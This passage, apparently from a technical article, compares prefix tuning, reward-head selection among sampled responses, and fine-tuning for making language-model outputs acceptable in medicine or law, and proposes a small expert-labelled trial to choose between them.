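A prefix is small and easy to remove, like a reward head, but it needs only one sample per answer and can make good responses more likely, as fine-tuning does. It also has fine-tuning's main drawback for a regulated user, which is that earlier test results no longer describe the output because the generator's probabilities have changed. A reward head that uses the same model needs to be trained with the prefix in place.

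Prefixes are also hard to combine. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias. The first lowered the toxic rate from 100% to 43%, but averaging the two prefixes brought it back to 100%. Training a single prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with some toxicity examples mixed in, gave a toxic rate of 58% and nearly eliminated explicit gender bias. Two reward heads don't interfere with each other because each computes its own score, but the developer still has to decide how to weigh the scores when they conflict.

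### Testing the choice in medicine or law

The closest studies each cover only part of the comparison that a hospital or law firm needs. Paramkusham covers medicine, law and finance but compares only fine-tuning methods. Deng and colleagues compare selection with fine-tuning on general safety prompts and leave open whether their head would work in other domains.

A small trial can show which method would help more. The developer could sample eight responses to each of 100 real prompts from the unchanged generator and have experts mark all 800 as acceptable or not. Suppose 60% of single responses are acceptable, 95% of prompts have at least one acceptable response among the eight, and the head picks an acceptable one for 75% of prompts. Selection has gained 15 of a possible 35 percentage points, and a better head could gain more. If only 65% of prompts have an acceptable response among the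 eight, even a perfect head could add just 5 points, so fine-tuning, a prefix or a stronger generator is the better choice.

The developer can then have experts compare the selected responses with single responses from a fine-tuned version, without telling them which is which. The developer should also test both systems on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and questions from other fields.

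If neither selection nor fine-tuning is good enough alone, the developer can select among the fine-tuned model's responses, as Deng and colleagues did. Selection may improve results less than it did with the original generator, because preference training can make the samples more alike. In Karouzos and colleagues' news-summary experiment, a measure of how much summaries of the same article differed in meaning was 0.46 after supervised training and 0.24 after DPO.
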